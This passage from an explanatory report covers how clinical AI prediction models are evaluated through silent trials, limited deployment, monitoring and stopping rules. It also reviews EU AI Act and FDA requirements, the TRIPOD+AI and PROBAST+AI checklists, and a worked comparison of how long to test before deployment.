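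2. Connect it to the live records, and save every prediction with the time and the exact inputs.
3. Hide the predictions from everyone who treats the patients.
4. Compare the predictions with what happened, and count the cases in which inputs were missing or late.

The number of patients a model cannot score can matter more than its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model finds 80 of every 100 ill patients in archived records. In live use, blood results have not arrived for 15% of patients, so the model gives them no score. If it still finds 80% of the ill patients it scores, it finds only 68 of every 100 overall. The rate calculated only from patients with a score would still be 80%.

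*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* includes a silent trial of a system that searches clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the colon or the heart muscle. From May to July 2025, the system processed 884 notes and made 36 judgements about each, or 31,824 in total. These covered how severe each side effect was, whether the treatment had caused it and how certain the diagnosis was, for both current and past events.

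The overall F1 was 0.76, with scores for individual conditions ranging from 0.71 for lung inflammation to 0.81 for thyroid inflammation. When rare categories were given as much weight as common ones, F1 was 0.52. The system agreed with human review on the cause in 87% of notes, on the certainty in 83%, and on the severity in only 62%. The margin of error should be calculated from the 884 notes rather than the 31,824 judgements, because judgements about the same note are related.

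The model performed worse than it had on old records, although it had not changed. The researchers had expected this, and attribute it to changes in how staff wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. These causes call for different responses, because a hospital can standardise how its staff write notes but not which patients it treats. Reweighting the old notes to match the new mix of patients would help to separate the two effects.

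The data a model receives in real use can be good enough even when some of it is missing. The protocol *Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography* describes a randomised trial of a model that helps choose which heart patients should have a scan instead of an invasive test. In pilot studies, some referral forms lacked data the model needed, but this had only a small effect on its performance.

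Silent trials work outside medicine too. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless, while officials kept choosing whom to help as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, and the model would have directed help to 17 people the existing system missed.

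With only 100 people, the true rate could be from about 14% to 31%. Rental assistance may also have kept some of the 12 recipients out of homelessness, in which case the model's predictions about them were right but were not counted as correct. The trial can't show whether assistance would have helped the other people on the list, so the researchers plan a randomised trial.

Most silent trials are too small to rule out rare failures. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one that covered 1,052 admissions over six months. Even if a model made no serious error in that many admissions, its failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Many tools never reach a silent trial. A review cited in *STEP* found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Seven of the 20 studies reviewed in *Real-World Implementation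 and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* relied on old records.

### Limited use and monitoring

A silent trial can't show what happens when people see the predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a tool saves pathologists work or time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends three further stages after the silent trial: small studies with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued surveillance.

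In the small studies, a hospital might show the alerts on one ward and keep all its usual checks, so that an alert can add a review but never cancel one. Researchers can then count how often doctors overrule the model and how often they follow it when it is wrong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends using the silent trial's findings to write limits on the model's use and a list of the information it needs. For a sepsis model, one limit might be not to rely on its score before the first blood count.

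Before monitoring starts, staff should agree on a rule for when to stop using the model. If a hospital expects two missed cases a month, six or more would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so six could trigger a pause. The count includes only the misses that somebody later discovers. Tracking the model's inputs gives an earlier warning, because a sudden rise in missing blood results is visible the same day.

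Once staff act on the alerts, false alarms also become harder to tell from successes, because early treatment may prevent the illness that the model predicted. Under the checklist in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, developers should therefore either show that the model did not influence care or describe a comparison group in which nobody saw the alerts.

### What laws and checklists ask for

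None of the main rules explicitly requires a test for spurious cues, though several include questions that could expose them. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the setting and the people the system is meant for. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and look for harmful biases and gaps.

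When a team states what its data measure, it comes close to comparing the label with the target. A team that had to write "cost measures how ill a patient is" might have noticed the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found. But the article does not prescribe a partial-input test, a stratified test or any other way of finding a shortcut.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stand-alone group includes systems for hiring and credit, and the other includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The amendment leaves the data requirements themselves unchanged, but three of its other provisions affect how much they will achieve:

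- A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, which could narrow Article 10 for medical devices.
- Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. Without such data, they could not compare a model's performance between ethnic groups.

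The most relevant text in the United States is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from the FDA, which regulates medical devices. It recommends that companies document their data management, validation, risks and monitoring plans, and collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The agency intends to decide which tests to ask for according to the risk. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so it can't require a test for spurious cues. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. The guidance it finalised in August 2025 is narrower and covers how companies can plan changes to a device in advance.

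TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, sets out what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model, including where the data came from, how and when they measured each input, how they defined the outcome, how they chose the sample size, and how users should handle missing or poor inputs. Researchers can comply without testing whether their model relies on shortcuts, as long as they report accurately what they did.

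PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. It has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes what the questions cover:

| Domain | What reviewers examine |
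|---|---|
| Participants and data | Where the data came from and whom they represent |
| Predictors | How researchers defined the inputs, and whether they are available at the time of use |
| Outcome | How and when researchers measured it |
| Analysis | Sample size, missing data, validation and leakage |

These questions would reveal that a white-cell count arrives an hour after the decision. The X-ray model that recognised two hospitals' scanners could still pass most of them, because its images are available on time, its labels are correct and its training and test data need not share any patients. A reviewer might object that the mix of hospitals is unrepresentative, but only if she knew how many patients at each hospital were ill.

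### Whether more evidence is worth the wait

If a tool works, longer testing delays its benefits to patients. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices, in return for more monitoring afterwards. The idea comes from an August 2026 discussion paper, which is not guidance. The paper would match the evidence required to the risk. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from tests on old patient data, through silent trials, to randomised trials.

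*Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, which reviews models that track changes in patients' eyes, takes a stricter view. Few of these models have completed the full sequence of tests, and the paper argues that this is no reason to relax the standard.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a group of hospitals could use a model for five years. There is a 60% chance that it would prevent eight deaths a year and a 40% chance that it would cause four, perhaps because staff pay less attention to patients it does not flag. If testing and monitoring always give the right answer in the end, the expected results are:

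| Policy | Deaths prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Use it now and never check | 16.0 |
| Test for six months, then use it only if it helps | 21.6 |
| Test for three years, then use it only if it helps | 9.6 |
| Use it now, and withdraw it after one year if it does harm | 22.4 |
| Use it now, and withdraw it after three years if it does harm | 19.2 |

Six months of testing is better than immediate use unless monitoring would expose a harmful model within 18 months. Three years of testing is worse than no testing. The case for early approval therefore depends on how quickly someone would notice the harm. The first Epic sepsis model gives little reason to expect quick detection, since three years passed between its release and the Michigan evaluation.

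The strictest evidence can take years to collect. If a model would reduce deaths from 10% of patients to 9%, a randomised trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with 2,000 such patients a year would need more than 13 years to enrol both groups. Several hospitals can run the trial together, or they can measure something that changes sooner, such as the time until patients get the right treatment, but faster treatment doesn't always mean fewer deaths.

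Those who favour faster approval can also point out that current practice has rarely passed such tests. A doctor who sees 300 patients with a condition each year would need ten years without a mistake to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Current practice also has unmeasured gaps. The review of emergency medicine describes a study in which an AI-assisted search of records found patients with hepatitis C whom standard care had missed. A fair comparison would test the doctors and the model on the same patients, measure the same outcomes, and weigh each kind of error the same way for both.

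There are reasons to ask for more evidence about a model than about a doctor. A doctor who overlooks a sign of disease affects only her own patients, and a colleague may catch the mistake, whereas a model with the same fault can overlook the sign in every hospital that uses it. One correction from the developer can fix the fault everywhere, but only if the hospitals install it, and many organisations were slow to replace Epic's first sepsis model.
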